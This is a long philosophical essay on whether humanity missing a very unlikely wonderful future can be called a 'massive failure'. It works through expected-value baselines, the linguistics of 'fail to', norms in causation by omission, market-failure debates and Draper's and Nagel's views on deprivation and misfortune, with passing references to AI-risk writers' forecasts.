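# Can missing a very unlikely good outcome be called a massive failure?

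## What is being claimed, and what is the objection?

Many people who write about humanity's long-term future believe that a wonderful future is possible but very unlikely. Some would call missing it a massive failure. Others find that phrase confused, because a future that nobody had good reason to expect does not seem like something humanity could fail to get. They disagree partly about the word "failure", and partly about what an outcome has to fall short of before it counts as bad and whether it matters how unlikely the better outcome was. The disagreement also bears on the idea of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the long-term value or potential of humanity's future, since philosophers dispute whether a merely mediocre future could count as one.

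In outline, the dispute runs as follows.

1. **The claim.** If the wonderful future does not come about, that will be a massive failure, even though it was always very unlikely.
2. **The objection.** "Failure" is the wrong word. The expected future is already a mess, and nobody fails by missing what was never going to happen.
3. **The reply.** A live path to the good outcome exists, even if one's own model gives that outcome a low probability.

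Both sides can agree that the wonderful future is very unlikely and that people will probably get a mess. The reply doesn't dispute this forecast but adds a claim about what people could do, which is different from what they are likely to do.

In the objection, the "expected future" means the default future, the one most likely to happen if people keep acting as observers now expect. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the dangers of advanced AI, describes human extinction as "the default outcome", but only if governments do not intervene to halt development. Such a forecast assumes a course of action that people can change. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder default, in which humanity survives and may live well, but has only a tiny fraction of the matter in a reachable universe of about 4 billion galaxies, while AI systems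 take the rest.

The "baseline" in that title is what this discussion calls the default future. Here, "baseline" means what someone compares an outcome with when they say it falls short. The two can differ, since a person may fully expect a mess and still measure it against something better.

### Unlikely disasters and absent goods

An "unlikely failure" could mean either a disaster that is unlikely to happen or the absence of a good outcome that is itself unlikely.

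If engineers build a bridge with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse and it collapses, that is a massive failure, however unlikely it was. For this reason, decision theory separates an outcome's value from its probability. To find the expected value of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Making an outcome less likely reduces its contribution to the sum but doesn't change its value.

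In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, considers a future in which humans never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human mind. He sees "no plausible path" to such a future, so to discuss it he supposes that our universe is a simulation whose operator keeps blocking the technology. He still says this future would be "a huge tragedy, relative to how good the future could go".

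Soares sorts futures into bins. The best is a "strong utopia", which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that but is still at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. If humanity never builds superintelligence and also escapes conquest by aliens, his odds, which he warns are off the cuff, work out at about 82% for one utopia or the other. He is therefore calling a future a huge tragedy solely because it falls short of the best, though he thinks it would probably be splendid by any ordinary standard.

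The same essay also has an example of an absent good. Soares thinks that if people build artificial general intelligence with anything like current techniques, the default result is a reachable universe turned into a valueless wasteland, and he calls this default "catastrophic failure". So here is a writer who expects an outcome and calls it a failure in the same breath. That is decent evidence that people do talk this way. It is weaker evidence that they are right to, because a wasteland is an easy case: it lacks the amazing future of Soares's title, but it lacks everything else too, including what people already have. An objector could happily call the wasteland a failure and still refuse the word for a mess, where life goes on with some real value in it and only the wonderful part is missing. The mess is where the dispute lies. (Whether "failure" also requires somebody who tried, or who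 ought to have tried, is a further matter.)

### "Never going to happen"

The objection gets some of its force from calling a very unlikely outcome "never going to happen", which exaggerates slightly by rounding a small probability down to zero. *Facts, Values and Quanta*, a paper on probability in physics, discusses the habit of treating extremely improbable events as impossible "for all practical purposes". Its example is Alice, whose chance of winning a lottery is 6 × 10⁻⁸. The paper argues that practical purposes always belong to a particular agent, so the same small probability may be negligible for one decision and not for another. A chance of one in a thousand is more than 16,000 times as large as Alice's, and when a whole future is at stake, it is hard to see for whose purposes it would be negligible. The objection would be stronger if it dropped "never" and relied on "very unlikely".

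How unlikely an outcome seems can depend on whether the probability comes from an inside or an outside view. An inside-view probability comes from a person's own detailed model of the case, before any allowance for mistakes in the model. Suppose someone thinks the wonderful future needs three things to go right in turn, and gives each a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones are in place. Multiplying these chances gives an inside-view probability of 0.001. An outside-view probability is based on how similar cases turned out or on what other people judge. For example, it might be based on how often people have succeeded at undertakings that looked about this hard at the start, and it could be higher or lower than 0.001.

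Soares separates his inside-view estimate from his confidence in the model behind it. He gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 on whether many advanced alien species are sentient, assuming his models contain no huge mistakes. He puts the chance of such mistakes at about one in four, and says he is not sure what his odds would be in that case. A person who says "my model gives the good outcome 0.001" has reported only the conditional estimate, not their confidence in the model. The reply to the objection uses this gap. It also relies on the separate idea that a path can be live, meaning that some person or group could take it with a real chance of success, even if hardly anyone expects them to.

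### One mess, three baselines

A simple example with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that the future can go in three ways. The best future is worth 1,000 and has a probability of 0.001. A mess is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.8. Ruin is worth 0 and has the remaining 0.199. *Levels of Doom* divides the possibilities in a similar way, into eutopia (a very good future), disempowerment and extinction. The probability-weighted average is

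(0.001 × 1,000) + (0.8 × 10) + (0.199 × 0) = 1 + 8 + 0 = 9.

Some researchers believe something close to the example, if not its exact figures. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, separates "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do survive. It leans towards a chance of survival above 80% and a surviving future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. In the example, the chance of avoiding ruin is 80.1%, and the average value of the futures that avoid it is about 11, or 1.1% of the best. (This counts the mess as survival, which someone might contest.) People who hold the "easy eutopia" view would not accept numbers like these. On that view, which Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes, society would reach a near-best outcome in a wide variety of futures without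 deliberately aiming at one, so the wonderful future is not unlikely and the dispute does not arise.

If the mess arrives, how far it falls short depends on the baseline. An expectation baseline is the probability-weighted average value of all the outcomes, which is 9. An adequacy baseline is the least value that counts as good enough, say 100. A best-attainable baseline is the value of the best outcome that people could still have brought about, which is 1,000 if the best future was within reach.

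| Outcome | Value | Probability | Against expectation (9) | Against adequacy (100) | Against the best attainable (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best future | 1,000 | 0.001 | 991 above | 900 above | equal |
| Mess | 10 | 0.8 | 1 above | 90 below | 990 below |
| Ruin | 0 | 0.199 | 9 below | 100 below | 1,000 below |

Ruin falls short of every baseline, which is why Soares's wasteland was an easy case. The mess falls short of some baselines but not others. If the baseline is expected value, humanity has done slightly better than average, and it sounds perverse to call that a massive failure. The objector can strengthen this point with a case where people learn that the best future is no longer possible, but not yet whether they will get the mess or ruin. The expected value of the remaining outcomes is 8 ÷ 0.999, or about 8.01, which is just under 1 point lower than before on a scale that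 runs to 1,000.

However, small changes in probability can move the expectation baseline a lot. If another 0.001 of probability shifts from ruin to the best future, the average rises to 10, exactly the value of the mess. If the best future's probability rises to 0.01, again at the expense of ruin, the average is 18, and the mess falls 8 short of it. Throughout, the mess remains by far the most likely outcome, at 0.8. "The expected future" can mean the most likely future or the average of them all. An objector who says that the expected future is a mess is describing the most likely one, and a very small chance of something very good can raise the average well above that.

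A different weakness of the best-attainable baseline is that almost everything falls short of it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theoretical work often scores AI agents against the best possible performance. Such a score doesn't separate beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones, since an agent can do much worse than the best possible and still leave people better off. They propose to start from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Anything lower is detrimental, but a detrimental outcome, such as a robot knocking over a vase, need not be catastrophic. They therefore add a second and usually far lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first value towards the second. *Consequentialist Objectives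 and Catastrophe* (2026) also does without the optimum. It sets the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between the results of a policy chosen in ignorance and the results of competently pursuing an unrelated goal.

Both papers are about the performance of agents, and they apply to whole futures only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because the example gives no value for today's world. The mess is a great improvement if today's world is worth 2 and a steep decline if it is worth 50, but the shortfall is 990 in both cases.

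A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says it is a mistake to picture futures as barren because they score close to zero compared with the best feasible one. A "common-sense eutopia" could be radically better than the present, with real joy and freedom, and still reach only a fraction of what is possible. So "mess" is a loaded name for an outcome worth 10, because we can't infer from the number alone whether the people living in it are miserable. Someone who calls the missing 990 a massive failure means that humanity passed up a great deal of value, and need not think that anyone's life is going badly.

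The claim and the objection may therefore both be correct about the numbers. "Massive failure" fits a comparison with the best attainable outcome, and arguably with an adequate one, while "nobody fails by missing what was never going to happen" fits a comparison with what there was reason to expect. The reply then has to show that somebody could have brought about the best future, because 1,000 is the value of the best attainable outcome only if they could have. If nobody could, the best attainable outcome was the mess itself, so the baseline drops to 10 and the shortfall of 990 disappears. The arithmetic cannot determine which of these comparisons a person has to make before calling something a failure.

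## When does something that does not happen count as a failure?

People call very few non-events failures. Snow did not fall on Cairo last July, but nobody would say it failed to fall. So "failed to" must mean more than "did not". If it also means that the event was likely, then by definition missing a very unlikely outcome can't be a failure, and the objector is right whichever baseline anyone prefers.

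### What "failed to" adds to "did not"

The linguist Karttunen (1971), in *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions*, sorted verbs by what a speaker who uses them must believe. Someone who asserts "Sam managed to solve the problem" must believe that Sam solved it, and someone who asserts "Sam didn't manage to solve it" must believe that he didn't. "Sam decided to solve it" leaves open whether he did. Karttunen called verbs like "manage" implicative. "Fail" belongs with "forget", "neglect" and "avoid" in a smaller group that works in reverse. If John failed to escape, he didn't escape, and if he didn't fail to escape, he did.

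Karttunen explains the difference between "failed to" and "did not" by proposing that each implicative verb stands for some decisive condition, such as effort for "bother", skill for "manage" and chance for "happen". "John didn't manage to kiss Mary" is appropriate only if John tried and did not succeed, while "John didn't kiss Mary" is appropriate even if he never thought of doing so. Karttunen treats "fail", in one of its senses, as equivalent to "not succeed", so in that sense it also implies an attempt.

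Later linguists argued about the other senses. Mackenzie reports in *Failing without trying* that Talmy Givón agreed that "John failed to kiss Mary" takes for granted that John tried, but noticed that people also use the verb where nobody is trying, as when a bomb fails to explode. Givón concluded that "failed to" in such cases just means "did not". Juhani Rudanko suspected that it also implies somebody's unfulfilled expectation. Luzón Marco (1999), in *Corpus analysis and pragmatics*, also found that "fail to" is used to deny an expectation, and linked it to both non-achievement and unfulfilled obligation.

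Egan (2018), in *The FAIL TO construction*, kept all of these senses and used three questions to sort real examples among them. Did the subject make an effort? If not, did the subject have a duty? If not, did the speaker expect the thing to happen? If all three answers are no, "fail to" expresses bare negation, as when a family of fish "fails to develop large nostrils". Bare negation was the most common sense in the original English texts, and translators rendered 21 of the 55 examples with plain Norwegian words for "not" or "neither". However, the senses are not sharply separated. In about a third of cases, the translation added or dropped a suggestion of effort, duty or expectation. Egan also sorted the examples alone, though he repeated the sorting after three months.

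We can test the candidates on some plain sentences.

| Sentence | Attempt? | Likely? | Obligation? | Is "failed" natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The climbers failed to reach the summit, which one party in a hundred reaches. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The forecast rain failed to arrive. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The witness failed to appear in court, as everyone had predicted. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
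| The plumber, who never studied physics, failed to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. | No | No | No | Only as a joke |

Any one of the three seems to be enough, and none is necessary. This fits van Leusen's remark in *The Accommodation Potential of Implicative Verbs* that what these verbs presuppose varies much more than what verbs like "regret" presuppose, since those always take a fact for granted. The climbers are the most relevant case for the dispute about the future. They knew the odds and tried anyway, and when they come down without reaching the top, nobody tells them that they didn't fail because their chances were low. An unsuccessful attempt seems to count as a failure even when success was impossible. For centuries people tried and failed to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, and in 1882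 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done.

So the objector cannot say that "failure" always implies that success was likely. At most, it implies this when there was no attempt and no obligation, and even that may be too strong. Mackenzie traces the sense of disappointed expectation to negation in general, because speakers deny something only when the listener is considering it or at least aware of it. It would be strange to say "They did not reach the summit" about people who had never gone near a mountain. If awareness is enough, the expectation behind "failed to" can be much weaker than a prediction of success. People who discuss a wonderful future at length are aware of it, even if they think it has only a one in a thousand chance of happening.

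Mackenzie's evidence also shows a pattern that none of the three candidates captures. In his 12,690 examples of "fail to" and "failure to", taken from a 100-million-word corpus of British English, the missing event is nearly always a good one. Among the hundred verbs that most often follow "fail to", only "break" is negative in itself, and in 28 of its 38 appearances the whole phrase describes something positive, such as breaking a deadlock. "Lose" appears twice, once with weight and once with egoism. There are exceptions, such as assassins failing to assassinate, but the assassin wanted that result. "Humanity failed to go extinct" sounds like a joke because extinction is undesirable. The claim uses "failure" normally in this respect, since everyone agrees that the wonderful future would be good. But desirability isn't enough to make a missed outcome a failure, since the plumber's Nobel Prize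 would be good too.

The verb "fail" also fits best when there is an endpoint at which it becomes clear whether the thing has happened. A person can fail to do something on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. So while the wonderful future is still possible, humanity has at most failed to secure it so far, and the claim that missing it *will be* a failure is correctly in the future tense.

*Causal semantics for implicative verbs* (Nadathur, 2023) offers a different account, which would make the reply about a live path part of the word's meaning. Others had proposed that "manage" presupposes effort, trying, intention or an unlikely result. Nadathur found real counterexamples to each, including musicians who managed to win an award "without even trying" and a party that managed to strengthen its position "as expected". She proposes that an implicative verb presupposes a prerequisite that is causally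 necessary for the outcome and, with everything else in place, sufficient for it. A speaker who uses the verb is then saying whether somebody met that prerequisite. In one of her examples, a man has no intention of spying, so it is odd to say either that he managed to send the enemy a message or that he didn't manage to, because no remaining step would have been enough.

Nadathur extends the account to "fail". If she is right, "humanity failed to reach the wonderful future" presupposes that humanity could have done something that would have been enough. The person who replies to the objector is asserting nearly the same thing, except that a live path offers only a real chance of success, while her prerequisite guarantees it. Squaring the circle also fits her account badly, because nothing the geometers could have done would have been enough. Perhaps "failed" needs an opening of this kind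 only when nobody has tried.

### People, hearts and harvests

The climbers failed as agents because they had a goal and didn't reach it. A heart has no goals, but its function is to pump blood, so it fails if it stops pumping, whether or not a doctor expected it to. A bridge can fail in the same way, except that its function comes from its designers. A thing can also have a function that it is unlikely to fulfil. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that the function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all sperm die without doing so.

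People say a harvest has failed when it falls far below some benchmark, such as what they need to eat or what the land usually yields. They say this even though a harvest has no goal and a drought that ruins it may be no one's doing.

Of these, a failure of humanity is best understood as falling short of a benchmark. Humanity doesn't look much like the climbers, because most people aren't trying to bring about a wonderful future, though some are, and humanity as a whole, unlike a company or a parliament, has no procedure for adopting a goal. It has no function either, unless one thinks that God or nature made people for a purpose. The wording of the claim also suits the benchmark reading, because the failure is that the wonderful future doesn't come about, and nobody is named as having failed. Within that failure, particular governments or companies can still fail as agents if they neglect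 things they ought to do.

On the benchmark reading, someone who calls an outcome a failure has to say why the benchmark applies to that case. It isn't enough that a better outcome is imaginable. A desert falls far short of a wheat field, but it does not have a harvest failure every year. Philosophers face much the same problem when they ask which absences count as causes.

### The neighbour and the monarch

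Suppose your neighbour promises to water your plants while you're away for the weekend but doesn't, and the plants die. The neighbour failed to water them. The King of England didn't water them either, but he didn't fail to do anything. Yet the plants would have lived if either of them had watered them. If an omission is a cause whenever the missing act would have changed the result, then the King caused the plants' death, and so did billions of other people.

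The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed that an omission causes a result only if the missing act would have been a *normal* way of preventing it. Watering the plants was normal for the neighbour, who had promised to do it, but not for the King. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, tested whether ordinary judgments follow this pattern.

In the first experiment, 58 participants (after exclusions) read about an invented game called Bash Ball. A player named Zach doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. Half of the participants read that the rules allowed Zach to speak to Harmon, and half read that the rules forbade it. A warning would have helped equally in both versions. But 21 of 29 participants agreed that Zach's failure to warn Harmon caused him to go out when the rules allowed Zach to speak, compared with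 7 of 29 when they didn't.

In the second experiment, 65 participants were asked about a machine that breaks down for lack of oil. In both versions of the story, Janet is expected to add the oil. For 37 participants, Kate was Janet's backup, and 92% of them said that Kate's not adding oil caused the breakdown. For the other 28, Kate had no such role, and 21% said this. About 95% of each group called Janet's omission a cause, so people will name two causes when both women have a role. The questions sensibly asked about Kate "not putting oil" in the machine, because "failing to" would have hinted at the answer.

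These are fairly large effects in small samples, and the participants were judging causes, not failures. A more serious limitation for the present dispute is that the experiments don't separate two senses of "normal", what usually happens and what ought to happen, which Henne and colleagues deliberately treat as one mixed class. A rule against speaking changes both what a good teammate ought to do and what anyone would predict. "Expected", as they use it of Janet, has the same double meaning. So we can't tell from the results whether Kate's omission stands out because she had a duty or because people would have predicted that she would add the oil, which is what the objector and the person making the claim disagree about.

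An earlier study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Henne and colleagues describe, comes closer. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but in practice both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants overwhelmingly blamed the professor for the problem. Since both had done what they usually do, the difference must come from the rule. This is decent evidence that what ought to happen matters separately from what usually happens, but it concerns actions, not omissions. The missing experiment would use a neighbour who has promised to water the plants but is known never to keep promises. I expect most people would say that this neighbour failed, as they do of the witness in the table. A survey could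 not settle whether predictable bad conduct lowers the standard itself, because that is a moral question.

Norms probably do not fully explain which absences count as causes. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms of double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing an outcome, are counterexamples. In some guns, for instance, a catch holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger moves the catch away. The catch's absence helps cause the shot, although the gun is working as it should. Nobody would say that the catch failed, so failure may depend on norms more than causation does.

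It also matters whether acting would have changed the outcome. *Marbles in inaction* (Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, 2017) reports two experiments in which people treated omissions as causes to the extent that the outcome would otherwise have been different. A defender's failure to block a shot, for example, counts for less if the shot would have gone in anyway. By analogy, a government that does nothing about the long-term future is more like the neighbour who made a promise if it has a duty to act and acting would have made a real difference. It is more like the King if it has no such duty or if nothing it could do would help.

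### Market failure as a precedent

Economists have long used the word "failure" for cases where nobody made an attempt or broke a promise, and where success was unlikely. Francis Bator, in *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (1958), described market failure as the failure of a more or less idealised system of markets to sustain desirable activities or stop undesirable ones. Suppose a factory's waste costs a fishery downstream 100 a year, and a filter that prevents the damage would cost the factory 60. Installing the filter would leave the two businesses 40 better off in total. If nobody makes the factory pay for the damage, economists expect it to keep polluting, but they still call the result a market failure. Someone who calls missing a very unlikely good outcome a massive failure is using the word in much the same way.

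Harold Demsetz objected to this practice in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), where he criticized Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention compared with an ideal. Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach because it compares a real institution with an ideal one, when the actual choice is always between real institutions. He thought it led people to assume, mistakenly, that the government must do better if the market is imperfect, and to treat real costs as if they could be abolished. He also thought it led them to blame an arrangement for problems that would disappear only if people were different, for instance if insured people were as careful as uninsured ones.

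Suppose that, in the factory example, negotiating and policing an agreement about the filter would cost 50 a year. That is more than the 40 the agreement would gain, so leaving the river dirty would be the best real option. The market would then fall short of the ideal by 40, but on Demsetz's approach it wouldn't fall short at all. If the agreement cost only 10 to run, it would bring a real gain of 30, and its absence could be called a failure on both approaches.

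Oliver Williamson turned the objection into a test in *The Mechanisms of Governance* (1996). He proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible alternative and put it into practice with expected net gains. This is stricter than it looks, because if the factory's owners can block every law against dumping, nobody can put the alternative into practice, and the dirty river counts as efficient. Williamson allowed that people could rebut the presumption, but critics can fairly complain that the test lets whoever blocks an improvement decide whether there was a failure.

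Ideal benchmarks are still worth keeping for two reasons. First, they help with diagnosis. The gap of 40 is a reason to look for a cause, and the theory behind it identifies one, which is that the factory doesn't pay for the damage. Second, people can make new arrangements feasible. Economists proposed tradable pollution permits in the 1960s, and in 1990 the United States Congress created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide from power stations. Someone who in 1960 compared the dirty air only with what existing institutions could achieve might have found no failure, and so no reason to invent a new institution.

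These are reasons to measure against an ideal, but they don't show that every gap is a failure. Engineers compare engines with a theoretical efficiency limit that no real engine reaches, and they don't call every engine a failure. I think Demsetz is partly right about the word "failure", because it is misleading outside a technical discussion when nobody could have closed the gap. This is compatible with the claim about the future, which uses the best *attainable* outcome as its benchmark. But a future that would require people to be much wiser or kinder than they are may not count as attainable.

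Williamson's test requires *expected* net gains, so the better outcome does not have to be likely. In the earlier example, shifting another 0.001 of probability from ruin to the best future raised the expected value by 1. A policy that did this would pass the test if people could put it into practice while giving up less than 1 in value elsewhere. Neglecting that policy would be a failure even by this strict standard, although the best future would almost certainly not come about even with the policy.

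### How big is a "massive" failure?

The word "massive" rules out defending the claim by saying that "failure" here means only that something didn't happen. Mackenzie points out that people can narrowly fail to win an election or fail dismally to assert their authority, but that "fail" takes such modifiers only when it means more than "not". His evidence concerns "fail to" rather than "a massive failure", but the same reasoning seems to apply, because a failure can only have a size if it is a shortfall from something.

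In the example, the mess falls 990 short of the best attainable future, which is massive on any reading. But whoever neglected the policy described two paragraphs above gave up an expected gain of only 1, minus whatever value would have been lost in carrying it out. If a different course of action would have raised the probability of the best future to 0.2, again by making ruin less likely, neglecting it would have given up about 199. So "massive" may describe how much better things could have turned out, or how much people lost in expectation by not acting. The first can be enormous while the second is small, so treating them as the same will exaggerate what anyone did wrong.

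Neither figure measures blame. A surgeon who does everything right in an operation with a 1% chance of success may still lose the patient. The loss is as large as it could be, but the surgeon deserves no blame. A guard who sleeps through a shift at a nuclear plant deserves a good deal of blame, even if nothing happens. Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they owed to others. It also doesn't add up the way losses do, since billions of small, excusable omissions might produce a huge shortfall.

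"Massive failure" can also describe conduct. When an inquiry finds "a massive failure of oversight", it means that officials fell far below the standard for their jobs, which they could have done even if the damage was slight. Listeners may therefore hear an accusation when the speaker meant only to say how much was lost. Henne and colleagues mention one explanation of the experiments on causation, which is that people call something a cause partly because they want to blame whoever did it. People may also be biased in the opposite direction, because they judge actions to be more causal than inactions, as Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) discuss in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*. If humanity loses the wonderful future by drifting rather than through a dramatic mistake, people may find it hard to see a failure at all, however much they have lost.

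## Is it a misfortune to miss a good that was never likely?

Even if everyone agrees that the mess falls 990 short of the best future, the objector can ask why anybody should mind, whether or not we call it a "failure". People miss countless unlikely good things every day, and they are right not to be upset about it. Philosophers have discussed this mostly in connection with death. The usual explanation is that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things in life, so defenders of that explanation have to say which deprivations are worth minding.

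### Plane crashes and magic lamps

Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, examines a formula that the philosopher Fred Feldman proposed in 1992. To measure how good or bad an event is for a person, Feldman takes the value of the life the person would lead if the event happened and subtracts the value of the life they would lead if it didn't. His example is his own death on a flight to Europe. Suppose the life that ends on the plane is worth 500 to him, and the life in which he lands safely and enjoys his retirement is worth 1,100. The value of his death on the plane is then 500 − 1,100 = −600, and Feldman concludes that it would be a "terrible misfortune".

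Draper doesn't dispute the −600, but he denies that the conclusion follows. He did not find Aladdin's lamp today, so no genie granted him three wishes. His life would be far better with the lamp, so by Feldman's formula, not finding it is enormously bad for him. Yet it would be very odd for him to say "I've suffered a terrible misfortune today." Draper concludes that the formula shows only whether an event is comparatively bad, meaning worse than the alternative. A misfortune is a comparatively bad event that also merits disappointment, sadness or some other negative response, and even a huge difference in value doesn't guarantee that an event merits such a response.

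An event "merits" a response here if the response fits it, whether or not the response is useful. If a dangerous animal is more likely to attack people who are afraid, they have good reason to stay calm, but the danger still merits fear. So we can't refute Draper by saying that mourning a lost future might inspire people to try harder, or support him by saying that it would only make them miserable.

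In the earlier example, the result of Feldman's formula depends on how one describes the event. If the event is "the best future does not come about" and people get the mess, the formula gives 10 − 1,000 = −990. If the event is "the mess arrives", the alternative is almost certainly ruin, which accounts for 0.199 of the remaining 0.2 of probability. The formula then gives 10 − 0 = +10, so the mess is good news. Anyone who makes the claim has to mean the first description and explain, in answer to Draper, why the wonderful future isn't humanity's Aladdin's lamp.

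### From Barcelona to the storm drain

Draper looks for the explanation by comparing cases. Suppose he has long planned a trip to Barcelona with his dearest friends but misses it because of unexpected jury duty. The trip is worth far less than three wishes from a genie, but missing it is a misfortune, though perhaps not a great one, and disappointment is fitting.

Draper rejects the explanation that the man had his heart set on the trip and never hoped to find the lamp. Even if finding the lamp were the central concern of his life, not finding it would be no misfortune, though wasting his time looking for it would be. By the same reasoning, missing a wonderful future does not become a misfortune merely because people care enough about it to devote their careers to it.

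Perhaps the difference is that jury duty took away something he would otherwise have had, while nothing in particular stopped him from finding a lamp that doesn't exist. An early entry on death in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a similar rule as a rough account of harm, on which an event harms people if it ensures that they will lack some good they would otherwise have had. The entry adds that the rule is open to objections, and one of Draper's cases would count against it. Someone offers $1,000,000 to the first person to climb Everest barefoot, and the cold will stop everybody who tries. Some foolish climber may be such that he would reach the summit if it weren't for the cold, but his failure to win the money is no misfortune.

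Draper's trip to Barcelona differs from the prize in that it was very likely to happen, and an unlikely event stopped it. Nobody could reasonably expect to get the lamp or the prize.

A losing lottery ticket falls between these extremes, since winning was possible but highly unlikely. Draper is inclined to say that losing is not a misfortune and merits only the mildest disappointment. But suppose a ticket-holder has the winning numbers and, in his hurry to collect the money, drops the ticket down a storm drain. That is a misfortune, because by then he was very likely to be rich, although he may console himself that he was unlikely to pick the right numbers in the first place.

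The lottery cases differ in when the person loses the money, and the wonderful future could also be lost at different times. Suppose its probability rose from 0.001 to 0.9 over the next century, and then a freak accident prevented that future. By Draper's reasoning, this would be a misfortune, however unlikely the good outcome looks today. A future that was never likely is more like the losing ticket.

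His last case makes the line between them less clear. A sweepstake finalist has a one-in-three chance of winning $1,000,000. The finalist will probably lose, but winning is "not terribly unlikely" and the prize is very large, so Draper is somewhat inclined to call losing a misfortune that merits rather severe disappointment.

### What principle E leaves open

Draper turns these judgments into a principle, which he calls E. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

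1. If it is highly likely that a person will receive a large benefit, and the person knows this and hopes to receive it,
2. but some event prevents this, and so prevents the person from leading a much more valuable life,
3. then, other things being equal, the event is a misfortune for that person, and severe disappointment is a fitting response.

"Likely" refers to objective chance, such as a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads. If belief were enough, a barefoot climber who felt sure of reaching the summit would suffer a misfortune when he failed. The words "other things being equal" deal with cases like that of a man who expects to inherit a fortune from a gravely ill aunt he has never met. If she recovers, he loses a large and likely benefit, but disappointment would reflect very badly on him. (Draper is inclined to call her recovery a misfortune for him anyway, which is a looser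 use of the word than the one here.)

Feldman's plane crash satisfies both conditions. He was very likely to survive the flight, he hoped to, and his death deprived him of more than half the value his life would have had. So Draper agrees that the crash would be a misfortune, but for a reason that doesn't apply to the lamp.

Missing a future with a probability of 0.001 does not satisfy E's first condition, but it may still be a misfortune, because E gives only sufficient conditions for one. Draper suspects that the second condition is necessary and the first is not, which is why the sweepstake matters. He also imagines a world so full of plague that almost everyone dies young. An early death is likely there, so E doesn't settle whether it is a misfortune, but Draper still finds it plausible that any early death that deprives a person of a great deal is an evil. An objector who takes E to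 mean that missing a good is a misfortune only if the good was likely would have to deny this.

Some other reasons for minding a deprivation have nothing to do with likelihood. A woman in a deeply sexist society may have no real prospect of developing her talents. Everyone can predict this, but Draper still calls it a misfortune, because she ought to have had the opportunity. The fitting response is resentment rather than disappointment. If the present generation owes its descendants a serious attempt at a good future, they could likewise resent a predictable failure to try. This seems a better argument for an adequate future than for the best possible one, since it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to the best. Draper also suggests that lacking goods people cannot fare well without, such as enjoyment, may merit dissatisfaction even when the lack is unavoidable.

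Another reason is loss, which Draper defines as being permanently deprived of a benefit one has already received. He argues that sadness is fitting when people lose someone or something they are attached to, however unavoidable the loss, and concludes from this that death at almost any age is a serious evil. The argument gives little reason to call missing the wonderful future a misfortune, because nobody has had that future. It applies easily to ruin, but to a mess only if the people in it have lost things that people have now.

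### Is the usual outcome just a more widespread tragedy?

Nagel (1970), by contrast, argues in *Death* that a deprivation is not harmless just because it is normal or certain. People generally regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel suggests that they may object only to evils beyond those that are inevitable. But dying at 82 may still be terrible, even if dying at 24 is worse. Everyone will die within a few score years, but that doesn't by itself show that it would not be good to live longer.

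In a later version of the essay, Nagel adds that if everyone were inevitably going to die after six months of physical agony, the inevitability would not make the prospect any less unpleasant. He asks why a deprivation should be different. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy. As things are, he writes, it may just be "a more widespread tragedy". Someone who thinks that humanity will almost certainly end up with a mess could similarly say that the mess would be a tragedy, even though a better outcome was never likely.

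Draper has two replies. First, agony involves distress, but a deprivation need not. It would be silly to be troubled by not being omnipotent, or by being unable to leap over tall buildings, and these limits are as inevitable as anything in Nagel's example. Second, Nagel repeats Feldman's mistake. If it would be good to live longer, it is comparatively bad not to, but it doesn't follow that anyone should be distressed about it.

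The second reply is sound, and it applies equally to anyone who infers a misfortune directly from the size of a shortfall. The first reply shows less, because omnipotence is only one example of an unavoidable deprivation that merits no distress. Others might merit some, and Draper says that any conclusion about this must be tentative until someone can explain the difference between the cases. More importantly for the dispute about the future, both philosophers are discussing benefits that no human being can have, whereas an outcome with a 0.001 chance is possible. Draper says that if deserts were littered with genies' lamps, failing to find one would be a misfortune. His most confident verdicts, on the lamp and on the barefoot climb, therefore apply to the wonderful future only if it is impossible too.

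Nagel does not think that every missed possibility is a misfortune. He concedes that we must "set some limits on how possible a possibility must be", which he considers the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and he thinks it wouldn't be one for human beings if they were naturally blind. But he doesn't say where the limit lies. Draper's cases don't locate it either, because a chance of one in a thousand lies between the finalist's one in three and the chance of winning a big lottery. Both philosophers think there is a limit, but neither gives the objector a reason to put it above 0.001 or the other side a reason to put it below.

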